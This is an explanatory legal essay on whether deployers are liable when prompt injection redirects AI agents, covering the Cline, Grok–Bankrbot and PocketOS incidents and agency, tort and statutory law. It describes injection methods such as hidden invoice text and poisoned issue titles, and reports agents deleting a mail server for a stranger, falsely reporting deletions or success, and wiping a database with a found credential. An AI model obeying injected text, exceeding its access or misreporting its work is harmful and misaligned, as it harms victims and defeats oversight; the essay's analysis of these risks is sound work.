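# When Outsiders' Instructions Redirect an AI Agent: The Legal Liability of Deployers

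## How outside text can redirect an AI agent, and who is involved

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions through tools, such as sending messages, making payments or running code. Businesses and public bodies use AI agents to sort email, pay suppliers, answer customers and maintain software. Much of this work requires the agent to read text written by strangers, some of whom write it to influence the agent. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not give. It can appear in an invoice, a web page or a customer complaint.

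When injected text leads an agent to pay a thief or release private records, the attacker may be anonymous, abroad or unable to cover the loss, so attention turns to the deployer, the organisation or person that put the agent to work for its own purposes. Several bodies of law could determine whether the deployer is liable, and lawyers have not settled which of them governs. In *Prompt Injection*, a note for the law firm Foley & Lardner, Millendorf (2026) thought it unclear whether failing to test for prompt injection would amount to negligence, raise product liability or fall under laws not yet passed.

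### How the agent's input comes together

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens (small units of text) and continues it one token at a time. The software around the model rebuilds that sequence at each step of a task. The deployer's standing instructions usually come first. The software then adds descriptions of the available tools, notes from earlier sessions, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched, such as an email or a file. If the model produces a tool call, such as a request to send a message to a particular address, the software carries it out and adds the result to the sequence for the next step.

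*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to break agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework. OpenClaw keeps an agent's persona, operating instructions and user profile in ordinary text files, which the agent can rewrite, and inserts them into the model's input on every turn. In one case study, an outsider got a document into an agent's memory and kept the ability to edit it. The agent then shared the link to the document with a second agent, although nobody had asked it to. Injected text may therefore cause harm well after an agent first reads it, and through a different agent.

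The model cannot verify the authority of any part of the assembled sequence. The standing instructions may identify the owner, but they do so only in text, which outsiders can also write.

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed that flaw by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no such separation. Suppose a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the recruiter's question and the candidate's sentence as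 parts of one passage. Developers can make a successful attack less likely by labelling the CV as data or training the model to give such text less weight, but David C doubts that anyone will remove the risk altogether.

David C would rather call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using privileges the outsider lacks. The description emphasises the privileges. A model that can only summarise email can at worst give a false summary, but one that can also send email could at worst send anything that an attacker with access to the mailbox could.

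### Direct injection, indirect injection and plain error

In direct injection, the injector (the outsider behind the text) addresses the system directly, for example by typing into a company's chatbot. In indirect injection, the injector, who may never use the system, plants the text in material that the agent will later retrieve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes the same distinction in its catalogue of attacks on AI, as MeriTalk reported. The distinction has some legal relevance because a person who types into a chatbot may have accepted its terms of use, while someone who poisons a web page may have had no dealings with the deployer.

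Injectors can sometimes redirect an agent just by asking. Shapira and colleagues found that the agents in their study would run file commands for almost anyone who asked, as long as the request did not look overtly harmful.

An agent can also fail without any instruction from an outsider. A payment agent might misread a decimal point or pay the same bill twice. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents turned short-lived requests into background processes with no stopping point, then reported success. In other cases, they said they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. The researchers attributed these failures to a gap between what the agents could do and what they could recognise as beyond their competence.

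The difference matters to a deployer because only in an injection case can it point to a wrongdoer whose act came between its own conduct and the harm. Proving which one happened may depend on records. David C advises operators to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every tool call. A deployer that kept only the agent's final actions could find it hard to show that anyone had injected instructions.

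### The five parties

The deployer decides what the agent is for, which tools it has, what material it reads and whether a person must approve its actions. It knows what harm a mistake could do in its business. It knows much less about how the model will respond to hostile text, but it has been publicly warned that such text exists. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom gave that warning in joint guidance on adopting AI agents, issued on 1 May 2026.

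The model provider, which trains and supplies the underlying language model, controls how readily the model follows instructions in injected text. The provider may learn a good deal about this tendency in general through testing, but it will seldom know that a particular customer has connected the model to a bank account.

The user gives the agent its task. The user may be the deployer's employee, such as an accounts clerk, or a member of the public using the deployer's service. Either way, the user probably cannot see the injected text or change the agent's permissions. The injector controls the injected text and knows its purpose, but may have to guess which model will read it and what tools that model has. The victim often controls nothing relevant and may not know that an AI agent handled the matter. Sometimes the victim is the deployer.

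In practice, one company may fill two of these roles, and others may supply parts in between, such as the developers of a framework like OpenClaw. One of the agents run by Shapira and colleagues deleted its owner's mail server at the request of someone who was not the owner. They asked, but did not try to answer, whether the fault lay with the person who made the request, the owner who had set no access controls, the framework's developers, who had allowed the agent unrestricted commands, or the provider whose training left the model open to persuasion.

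### Three invented cases

The three cases below are fictional, figures included. Assume in each that nobody can trace the injector.

- **The invoice case.** A manufacturer uses an AI agent to read incoming invoices and pay them. It owes a supplier $80,000. Hidden text in an invoice makes the agent send that sum to a thief's account. The supplier has not received its money, and the manufacturer no longer has it. One of them will end up bearing the loss, and which one depends on whether the manufacturer must pay again.
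- **The records case.** A clinic's AI assistant answers support tickets and can look up patient files. An outsider submits a ticket containing hidden text, and the assistant sends 2,000 patients' records to that outsider. The patients suffer the loss of privacy, along with any fraud or distress that follows. The clinic has its own costs in dealing with the breach.
- **The package case.** A software firm's coding agent reads bug reports that anyone may file, and it can publish new versions of the firm's product. Text in one public report makes it publish a tampered update, which reaches 4,000 machines. The harm falls on the owners of those machines, many of whom have had no contact with the firm beyond installing its software.

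Nobody in these cases steals a password or forces a lock. The agent already had permission to pay, to open files or to publish.

### What has happened so far

The closest real event to the package case happened to Cline, the maker of an open-source AI coding tool. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up an agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude, that could run commands and sorted problem reports. Anyone with an account on the code-hosting site GitHub could file a report. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) showed that a report's title could carry instructions to the agent, and that an intruder could go on from there to obtain the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Khan tested the injection only on a copy of the project. He reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, sent several further messages, received no substantive reply and disclosed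 it publicly on 9 February.

Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes of that disclosure but deleted the wrong credential while replacing the stolen ones, according to its *Post-mortem* (2026). Khan passed on an anonymous claim that the stolen credentials still worked, and the company replied that it had revoked them all. On 17 February someone used the surviving credential to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. That version was available for about eight hours, and grith.ai's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. The damage was slight because OpenClaw is legitimate software and Cline found no theft of user data.

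Injection probably led to the intrusion, but the public evidence doesn't prove it. Khan saw signs of tampering in Cline's release system between 31 January and 3 February. He called the report-sorting agent the most obvious way in but said it was unclear whether the intruder had used it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a security newsletter, gives a more definite account, in which a bug hunter found Khan's test before he published it and used the same flaw against Cline. Even if that is right, a person with a stolen credential published the bad release. In the invented package case the agent does so itself, which shortens the chain of events and, if anything, worsens the deployer's position.

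A theft in early May 2026 is a clearer case of injection. An attacker drained cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI. The original message has since disappeared, but CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructed the events from public posts. The attacker posted Morse code on the social network X, and Grok translated it in a public reply. The translation was addressed to Bankrbot, an agent that moves cryptocurrency on request. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order and transferred tokens worth between $155,000 and $200,000. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, lists the theft in *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) as an incident with realised harm to property.

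Bankrbot's developer said that 80% of the money had been returned and that talks over the rest would follow. The developer also disclosed that an earlier version of the agent had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of relay, but that a rewrite had left out that guard. The parties are hard to label because xAI both built and ran Grok, a different business ran the agent that paid, and, according to the developer, whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the wallet.

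Reports of attempts are easier to find than reports of losses. In October 2026 the email security company Sublime Security caught a fraud campaign that resembles the invoice case. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) relays that the campaign used false invoices for about $88,000, addressed mostly to financial controllers. Invisible text instructed any email agent to forward the message to what looked like an accounts-payable address. The text contained no instruction to pay anyone, and Trent mentions no victim. When Sublime tried the message on several models, some never showed the hidden text, some repeated it in a summary and some recommended reporting the email.

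Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that Zscaler also found websites with hidden text meant to induce agents to make cryptocurrency payments. But in May, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims. In June, Scholten and Filar's *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (2026) reported that almost all the injections Sublime had seen in the wild were meant to make AI security filters misjudge an email, which does not by itself move money.

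Most of the alarming stories come from researchers working with permission or on their own equipment. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, sent a €0.02 transfer with instructions in the description field. When the recipient asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it could deliver a convincing phishing message. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke agents within ten days in July.

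*Agents of Chaos* reports a demonstration close to the records case. An agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number but disclosed it when asked to forward the whole email thread. Another agent in the study rejected every injection the researchers tried, including more than 14 variations on false authority tags. When one researcher sent two agents running on the same model the same request to move a file, one complied and the other refused. Such demonstrations show that a kind of harm is possible, but they give little evidence of how often it reaches anyone outside a laboratory.

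### The basic kinds of liability

Contract liability arises from promises. In the invoice case, the manufacturer agreed to pay for goods, and the supplier can sue for the price without showing that anyone was careless. Tort, which continental lawyers usually call delict or non-contractual liability, covers wrongs against people whether or not they have an agreement with the wrongdoer. The machine owners in the package case would look first to tort if they had no contract with the software firm. Negligence is the most familiar tort.

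Statutory liability comes from legislation that places duties on particular people or activities. The clinic in the records case has duties under data protection law, and a regulator may be able to fine it even if no patient sues. Some statutes also let the injured person claim compensation, so the same leak could expose the clinic to a fine, a statutory claim and a claim in tort.

In a criminal case, the state must meet a higher standard of proof than in a civil case and, for most serious offences, must show that the accused had a guilty state of mind. The injector is the obvious person to prosecute, although Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that the main US computer crime statute fits injectors badly because they never enter the victim's system themselves. Khanna also proposes a civil duty for deployers to take reasonable precautions. A deployer deceived by an injector will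 rarely have the guilty mind that a serious offence requires, so its legal risk comes mostly from civil suits and regulators.

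## Whether the agent's act counts as the deployer's own

Attribution means treating what a machine does as the act of the person who runs it. If a clinic's fax machine sends a patient's file to the wrong number, a court will say that the clinic sent the file. If a clerk sends it, the clerk may be personally liable, and the clinic may also be liable as the clerk's employer, however well it supervised the clerk. The clinic's liability would then be vicarious, which means that it is liable for another person's wrong because of its relationship to that person, without being at fault itself. The usual example is respondeat superior, the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. Unlike attribution, vicarious liability requires a second legal person who has committed a wrong.

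Attribution settles only who acted. In the records case, it prevents the clinic from arguing that the assistant, rather than the clinic, disclosed the records. If the patients' claim depends on carelessness, the clinic can still argue that it took reasonable care.

### Neither a legal person nor a legal agent

A legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Legislatures have given that status to corporations, so a legal person need not be human, but US, English and EU law do not give it to AI systems. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. By October 2020 the Parliament had changed course and stated that AI systems have no legal personality. The UK Supreme Court held in *Thaler v Comptroller-General* (2023) that a machine called DABUS could not be an inventor under patent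 law, because an inventor must be a natural person. Idaho and Utah have passed statutes against AI personhood.

One practical reason for this reluctance is that an AI agent cannot pay damages or appear in court, as the US law firm FKKS points out. If the law held the clinic's assistant responsible, 2,000 patients would have a claim against something with no money. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI defences, quotes a similar warning from the legal scholar Michael Duffy that companies profiting from AI could escape liability for the harm it does.

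A legal agent is a person with authority to act for someone else, whom lawyers call the principal. The usual US reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of case law by the American Law Institute. Courts often follow it, though it is not legislation. Under § 1.01, the principal must show assent to the agent acting on their behalf and under their control, and the agent must consent. An AI agent has no legal capacity to consent, even if it outputs the words "I agree".

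Under the *Restatement* (§ 1.04, comment e), a computer program cannot be a principal or a legal agent. It is an instrumentality, or tool, of the person who uses it. If it malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user faces the same consequences as if any other tool had malfunctioned. The Institute qualified this with the words "at present", leaving room for the law to change.

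The comment helps the victims in all three invented cases, but it leaves open who is using the tool when an injector redirects it. A deployer could draw a weak comparison to a thief who drives away in a parked car, since the thief is the one using it. But when the manufacturer's agent read the invoice, it was doing the manufacturer's work, using the manufacturer's account and credentials. The injector supplied some text and controlled nothing else. Although the comment was not drafted with this dispute in mind, a court following it would probably still treat the agent as the manufacturer's tool.

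### The case for agency law by analogy

Some writers would apply agency law anyway. Schneier (2026), a security technologist, argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their mistakes and bound by contracts that its human agents sign in its name. Schneier thinks a lighter rule for AI would reward companies for replacing staff with software.

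In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) observe that much of the law depends on what a person intended or knew. Current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a company might avoid liability by having a program do what an employee used to do. Ayres and Balkin answer that the law can already judge conduct without looking into anyone's mind. It can presume that people intend the foreseeable results of their acts, require reasonable care or impose strict liability, which needs no fault. They would apply such objective standards to AI programs, with the people and companies that design, deploy and use the programs bearing the consequences. Their reason is that a business should not owe less care because it has replaced a human agent with an AI agent.

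*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown. Ohm agreed that AI agents do not act independently of their creators, but he thought the hacking statutes were a poor fit because they require a person to act intentionally. Even if the law treats an agent's act as the company's own, that requirement is not met when no person intended the act.

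How demanding the objective standard would be for an injected agent depends on whether a court compares the agent with a careful human or examines the deployer's precautions. A careful accounts clerk will telephone the supplier about new bank details on an invoice and will not obey a line of white text ordering a payment. If the agent must behave as well as that clerk, the deployer will lose almost every injection case. A deployer with good controls may win if the court asks only whether it took reasonable steps to reduce the risk. Ayres and Balkin's emphasis on reasonable risk reduction by people and companies fits the second approach better, although their rule against substitution favours the first.

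*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted anonymously to the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, objects to the analogy between AI agents and legal agents. Agency law is designed for people who might put their own interests first, and it deters them with duties and the threat of liability. A model has no savings or reputation to lose. Its trainers, hosts, application developers and users all influence its behaviour, so it cannot give one principal undivided loyalty. It also cannot be a subagent, someone a legal agent appoints to do part of the work, because subagents are personally liable to the principal. The paper concludes that the only plausible legal agent is the company providing the service, which would take full responsibility for what its AI agents do.

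Much of this concerns whether users can trust their own agents, so it has less force when the claimant is an outsider. The patients in the records case care whether the clinic can disown what the assistant did, not whether the assistant was loyal to the clinic. *Agents Aren't Agents* and Schneier take similar positions on that question.

A company, rather than its software, can be the legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, which supplies AI tools that employers use to screen job applicants. According to FKKS, the theory is that Workday could be liable as an agent of those employers.

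Whether the law treats an AI system as a tool or an agent also affects the deployer's defences. Employers can sometimes escape liability for an employee who acted outside the scope of the job, and principals can sometimes deny that an agent had authority. These defences don't apply to a tool such as a fax machine, which has no job or authority to exceed. A victim who argues for the agency analogy may therefore give the deployer defences that it would not otherwise have.

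### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares before flying to a grandmother's funeral. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, required passengers to request the discount before travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes.

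Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have followed the link. It also denied liability for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In his February 2024 decision, tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that Air Canada was in effect claiming the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Many later accounts, including the BBC report quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, wrongly attribute Rivers's phrase to the airline.

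Rivers rejected the argument. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Moffatt had no reason to suspect that one part of the site was less accurate than another. The tribunal awarded C$812.02, including interest and fees.

Attribution alone did not make Air Canada liable, though the decision is often cited as if it had. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Rivers also had to find that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. If an injector had planted the false refund rule, the words would still have been the airline's, but the airline could have argued that its precautions against tampering were reasonable.

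The attribution reasoning should extend to acts other than speech, because an agent that pays invoices is as much a part of the manufacturer's business as a chatbot is part of an airline's website. The rest of the decision applies less widely. The patients in the records case did not rely on anything the assistant told them, so they would need a different claim. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts, even in British Columbia.

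### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

A German court went further in a case about the summaries that Google places above its search results. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) dates the ruling to 12 June 2026, but *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (PPC Land, 2026), which draws on a certified copy of the judgment, dates it to 28 May.

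In January 2026, searches combining a publisher's name with the German word for a scam produced summaries that began with "Yes". The summaries described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and linked it to companies accused of trapping people in subscriptions. The first source cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher. The publisher and a related company complained to Google on 2 February. A similar summary was still appearing eight days later, and the two companies asked Munich Regional Court I for an injunction.

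Google relied on decisions in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had limited search engines' liability for other people's content. It also argued that users know not to trust AI output blindly and can check the links. The court rejected both arguments and treated the summaries as Google's own content. The summaries had their own wording and structure, and Google had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms. Most importantly to the court, the summaries contained claims that appeared in none of the linked sources. The publishers would have had nobody else to sue, since no other website had made those claims. The court ordered Google to stop repeating most of the statements or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

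Of the court's reasons, Google's control over the system applies most easily to an agent following injected instructions, because a deployer also chooses to run the system and decides what it can do. The court's emphasis on invented claims weighs against treating the agent's act as the deployer's own, because in an injection case an outsider wrote the harmful content or command. The lack of anyone else to sue is only partly comparable, because the publishers had no other possible defendant, whereas the patients in the records case have one whom nobody can find.

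The ruling has other limits. It concerned statements, and it granted a preliminary injunction. German law does not require proof of fault for such an injunction, but it ordinarily does for damages in tort. The judgment was also open to appeal, and Security Management (2026) reported that Google planned to file one.

### Whether injected output is someone else's content

Google told The Decoder that its AI summaries are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). In an injection case, a deployer could similarly argue that the agent only passed on what the injector wrote.

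In the United States, this argument leads to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Its main provision bars courts from treating the provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from another "information content provider". The statute defines that term as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Two parties can therefore be content providers for the same material, and a service that helped create it loses the protection. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the federal appeals court for the western states asked whether a website had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful.

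A deployer has its best argument when an AI agent repeats the injector's words exactly. If an injector plants a libel in a product review and a shop's chatbot repeats it verbatim, the shop can argue that the reviewer supplied the information. The argument weakens once the model rewrites the text or adds to it. For this reason, Schneier regards AI summaries as closer to newspaper articles than to search results. During oral argument at the Supreme Court in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated content, but the Court decided the case without ruling on the point.

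The argument matters less for agents that act, as the Grok theft shows. Grok's public reply was a translation of the attacker's Morse code, so the attacker could fairly be called the reply's author. But the loss came when Bankrbot transferred the tokens, and making a payment is different from publishing information.

The same difficulty arises in all three invented cases. In the invoice case, the supplier wants the price of goods, which has nothing to do with publishing. In the records case, the injector supplied the instruction, but the files came from the clinic, and the patients complain that the clinic failed to protect them. The package case is closer, because the injector may have written the malicious code, but the machine owners would reply that the firm released it as its own product and that they are suing over unsafe software. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same appeals court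 allowed a negligent design claim against the maker of Snapchat because the duty to design a reasonably safe product was separate from its role as a publisher. FKKS notes that plaintiffs suing over chatbots already plead defective design to avoid Section 230.

European law offers deployers little more protection. The EU's Digital Services Act exempts hosts from liability for information they store at a customer's request, but PPC Land reports that Google lost that exemption once the Munich court classified the summaries as its own. At most, the exemption might cover the clinic's storage of the hostile support ticket, but it would not cover sending the files.

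### California's AB 316

In California, a deployer sued over harm allegedly caused by its AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule is in § 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, added by AB 316, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026) covers defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. Deployers are covered because they use it.

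The legislature acted as a precaution. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence and cited *Moffatt* as an example of a failed attempt. The committee also stressed that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. Utah had passed a comparable rule in 2024, limited to consumer protection law.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) records that Senate amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available. The enacted section allows any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability. It also allows evidence about the comparative fault of any other person or entity. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous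 AI Defense* therefore describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted".

AB 316 seems to leave deployers the defence that an outsider directed the agent. This defence blames a person who used the AI to cause harm, which is nearly the opposite of saying that the AI acted autonomously. The deployer may try to prove the outsider's fault, and AB 316 does not require it to identify that person. Existing law on causation still determines whether the outsider's act is a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves an earlier careless party of liability.

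The plaintiff can reply that the injector writes the text, but the model must process it and produce the tool call. A deployer that calls this last step unpredictable and beyond its control comes close to raising the forbidden defence. A court could admit evidence of the hidden text and still refuse to hear the argument that nobody was responsible for the model's response to it. The Senate committee listed "adversarial inputs" among the circumstances in which automated systems make critical errors, so it was aware of hostile input when it considered the bill.

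AB 316 gives deployers another reason to log what their agents read. If the software firm in the package case kept only the published update, its only explanation may be that the agent did it, which California law no longer allows as a defence.

### Ferguson's statement on AI agents

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar position at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, as quoted in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026). Asked about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website, Ferguson promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and rejected the idea that they "have wills and desires of their own". He added that in many incidents where companies had said an agent broke loose, the audit trails showed that someone had instructed it.

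Ferguson compared AI to a hammer and said that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences. The comparison works well when a company's own staff gave the order. In the records case an outsider gave it, so under this comparison the injector should be the first to suffer the consequences. The comparison doesn't settle what should happen to a deployer who left the agent open to outsiders' instructions.

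The consultant Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the statement has no legal force of its own. Brinsa also describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small software company. A coding agent had explicit safety rules, but it found a credential that could delete the company's live data and used it, erasing the database and its backups in about nine seconds. No outsider was involved, but the example helps to separate an agent's instructions, which an injector can supply, from its access, which comes from the deployer or someone the deployer relied on.

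Ferguson's earlier record suggests some caution about extending liability. In a 2024 dissent, he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake consumer reviews. Brinsa summarises the dissent as requiring that a provider know, or have reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law. A deployer could use that reasoning to argue that it had no reason to expect this particular injector, although the joint government guidance of May 2026 makes it harder to deny having reason to expect injection in general.

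## Vicarious liability for an agent that obeyed a stranger

An employer can be vicariously liable even if it chose, trained and supervised its staff well. That makes respondeat superior attractive to a victim who can show what an AI agent did but cannot show that the deployer was careless. Applied to an AI agent, the argument has four premises:

1. The deployer stands in the position of an employer.
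2. The AI agent stands in the position of an employee.
3. The AI agent committed a wrong.
4. The wrong fell within the scope of the agent's work.

If all four premises are true, the deployer must pay, whatever precautions it took, but it can avoid liability by defeating any one of them. Prompt injection mainly affects the premise about scope, because the deployer can say that the agent was doing the injector's work at the time. The other three premises raise difficulties for any such claim, even without an injector.

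### The deployer as employer and the agent as employee

Section 7.07 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* defines an employee as a legal agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how the work is done. A deployer usually has that control. It writes the standing instructions, chooses the tools and can stop the agent mid-task, which gives it more control than most employers have over a person. But the definition covers only legal agents, and an AI agent cannot be one because it is not a legal person.

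In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) proposes that courts look at function instead. An algorithm would count as employed if a company substantially controlled it and substantially benefited from it, and the company would then be liable as if the algorithm were a human employee. The manufacturer's payment agent would easily qualify. This would change the law. Courts usually work out a company's state of mind from its employees' minds, as Oxford Law Blogs' *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* (2019) explains. An algorithm is not an employee and has no mind to examine, so respondeat superior cannot currently apply to it.

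It may also be hard to say who the employer is. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, would choose whoever has the most power to affect the AI's actions through monitoring, supervision and guidance. Early in an AI agent's development, that will often be its designer or manufacturer, but as its use spreads, it is more likely to be the operator or owner. If several parties share control, Lior would make them jointly and severally liable, so the victim could recover the whole loss from any of them.

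A deployer that rents its agent from a software company can also argue that the company is an independent contractor, a business that decides for itself how to do the work. Employers are not generally vicariously liable for contractors. The clinic in the records case could try this argument if a vendor ran the assistant from start to finish, but it would be weaker if the clinic had written the instructions and connected the patient files itself.

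### Whether the agent committed a wrong

Vicarious liability is secondary, meaning that it depends on someone else being liable first. A delivery company is vicariously liable for its driver's crash only if the driver did something wrong. An AI agent owes nobody a legal duty, so it cannot breach one and has no liability to pass on to its deployer. Diamantis (2021) argues in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that the difficulty arises even earlier, because liability requires an injurious act and only people act.

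English judges once disagreed about whether vicarious liability attributes the employee's act or the employee's liability to the employer. If it attributes only the act, the court must then ask whether the employer has committed a tort. The House of Lords preferred to attribute the liability in *Staveley Iron & Chemical v Jones* (1956). Attributing the act would suit an AI agent better, since a machine can do something without being liable for it. But this would give the victim little more than the attribution described in the previous section, because the victim would still have to show that the deployer, treated as having done the act, was at fault.

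A court could avoid this problem by asking whether the agent's conduct would have been wrongful if a person had done it. Ayres and Balkin favour objective standards of this kind. For negligence, the court would compare the agent with a careful human in the same job, so the vicarious claim would weaken as the injected text became more convincing. A hidden payment order would not fool a careful clerk, but a well-forged notice of new bank details might, and there would then be no negligence for which the employer could be vicariously liable.

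Whether an injected agent "did wrong" depends on which tort the victim alleges. Deceit requires a dishonest state of mind, which an AI agent lacks, so the claim would fail however much harm the agent did. False imprisonment requires an intention to confine someone but no intention to do wrong, so an employee who detains a customer in the honest belief that the police have ordered it may still have committed the tort.

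### Scope of employment

Under § 7.07, an employee acts within the scope of employment when doing assigned work or engaging in a course of conduct that the employer controls. An act is outside that scope if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Lawyers often describe this as the difference between a detour and a frolic. "Frolic" comes from *Joel v. Morison* (1834), an English case about a cart that knocked down a pedestrian. The judge told the jury that the driver's master would be liable if the driver had made a detour while on the master's business, but not if he was "on a frolic of his own".

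Disobedience does not by itself take an employee outside the scope of the job. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers in writing not to obstruct rival buses. One driver obstructed a rival anyway, and the company was liable because he was still driving its bus to win its passengers. So a deployer could not avoid vicarious liability by showing that it had told its agent to ignore orders found in invoices. The instruction might help to show that the deployer took care, but care is no defence to a vicarious claim.

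There are good reasons to treat obedience to injected text as assigned work done badly. The manufacturer set up its agent to read invoices and pay them, and the agent read an invoice and made a payment. The software firm set up its agent to read bug reports and publish updates, and the agent read a report and published an update. A human clerk who pays a fraudster's bill while working through the day's invoices is plainly within the scope of the job, even though only the fraudster benefits, because the clerk is trying to pay the employer's bills.

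The deployer can reply that the clerk in that example was deceived, while some injections work more like a bribe. An invoice with false bank details misleads the agent about where to send money it was already trying to send. But hidden text might tell the agent to set aside its owner's instructions and work for someone else. A clerk who knowingly did that would have begun an independent course of conduct. On this view, a court would have to read the injected text and decide whether it misled the agent about its task or gave it a new one.

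The test in § 7.07 depends on what the employee intended, but an AI agent has no intentions of the human kind. A court could look for evidence in the reasoning that many agents write out as they work, but Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that this text may not reflect how the agent actually operates. Lior would drop the inquiry into intent. In her view, AI agents exist to carry out the functions people gave them, so they "have no frolics to engage in" and nothing they do can exceed the scope of the principal's liability. She applies this even to an AI that pursues its task in a way nobody wanted. Injection is a harder case for her view because the purpose that caused the harm came from outside, and an agent with no purposes of its own may still depart from the principal's business to serve a stranger's.

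Some US courts apply a broader test, which would help victims. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to a Coast Guard ship in dry dock turned valves on the dock and flooded it. Although his act served no Coast Guard purpose, the federal appeals court in New York held the government liable because an enterprise should answer for accidents characteristic of its activities. Obeying planted text is characteristic of AI agents that read strangers' messages. A court following *Bushey* could therefore put all three invented cases within the scope of the agent's work without deciding whose purpose the agent was serving.

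English law requires a close connection between the wrong and the work. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), which also concerned leaked records, an internal auditor with a grudge had been given payroll data to pass to the company's external auditors, and he published the details of almost 100,000 colleagues online. The Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a vendetta and not his employer's business. It was not enough that his job gave him the opportunity. The clinic could argue that its assistant likewise served only a hostile purpose. But the auditor knew what he was doing and why, whereas the assistant had no purpose apart from its instructions and sent the files in the course of answering a ticket.

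### Whether the injector borrowed the agent

Employers sometimes lend workers to each other. A crane company may send a crane and its driver to a building site, where the driver injures someone while following the site manager's directions. The borrowed-employee doctrine determines which business is vicariously liable. Lawyers call the lender the general employer and the borrower the special employer. Courts consider who controlled the details of the work, whose business it served, how long the loan lasted, who supplied the tools and who paid. The *Restatement* also gives weight to which employer was better placed to prevent the injury.

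A deployer could argue that an injector who takes control of its agent has become the special employer, because the injector chose the act, determined its details and received the benefit. If control is the test, the deployer no longer had it when the harm occurred.

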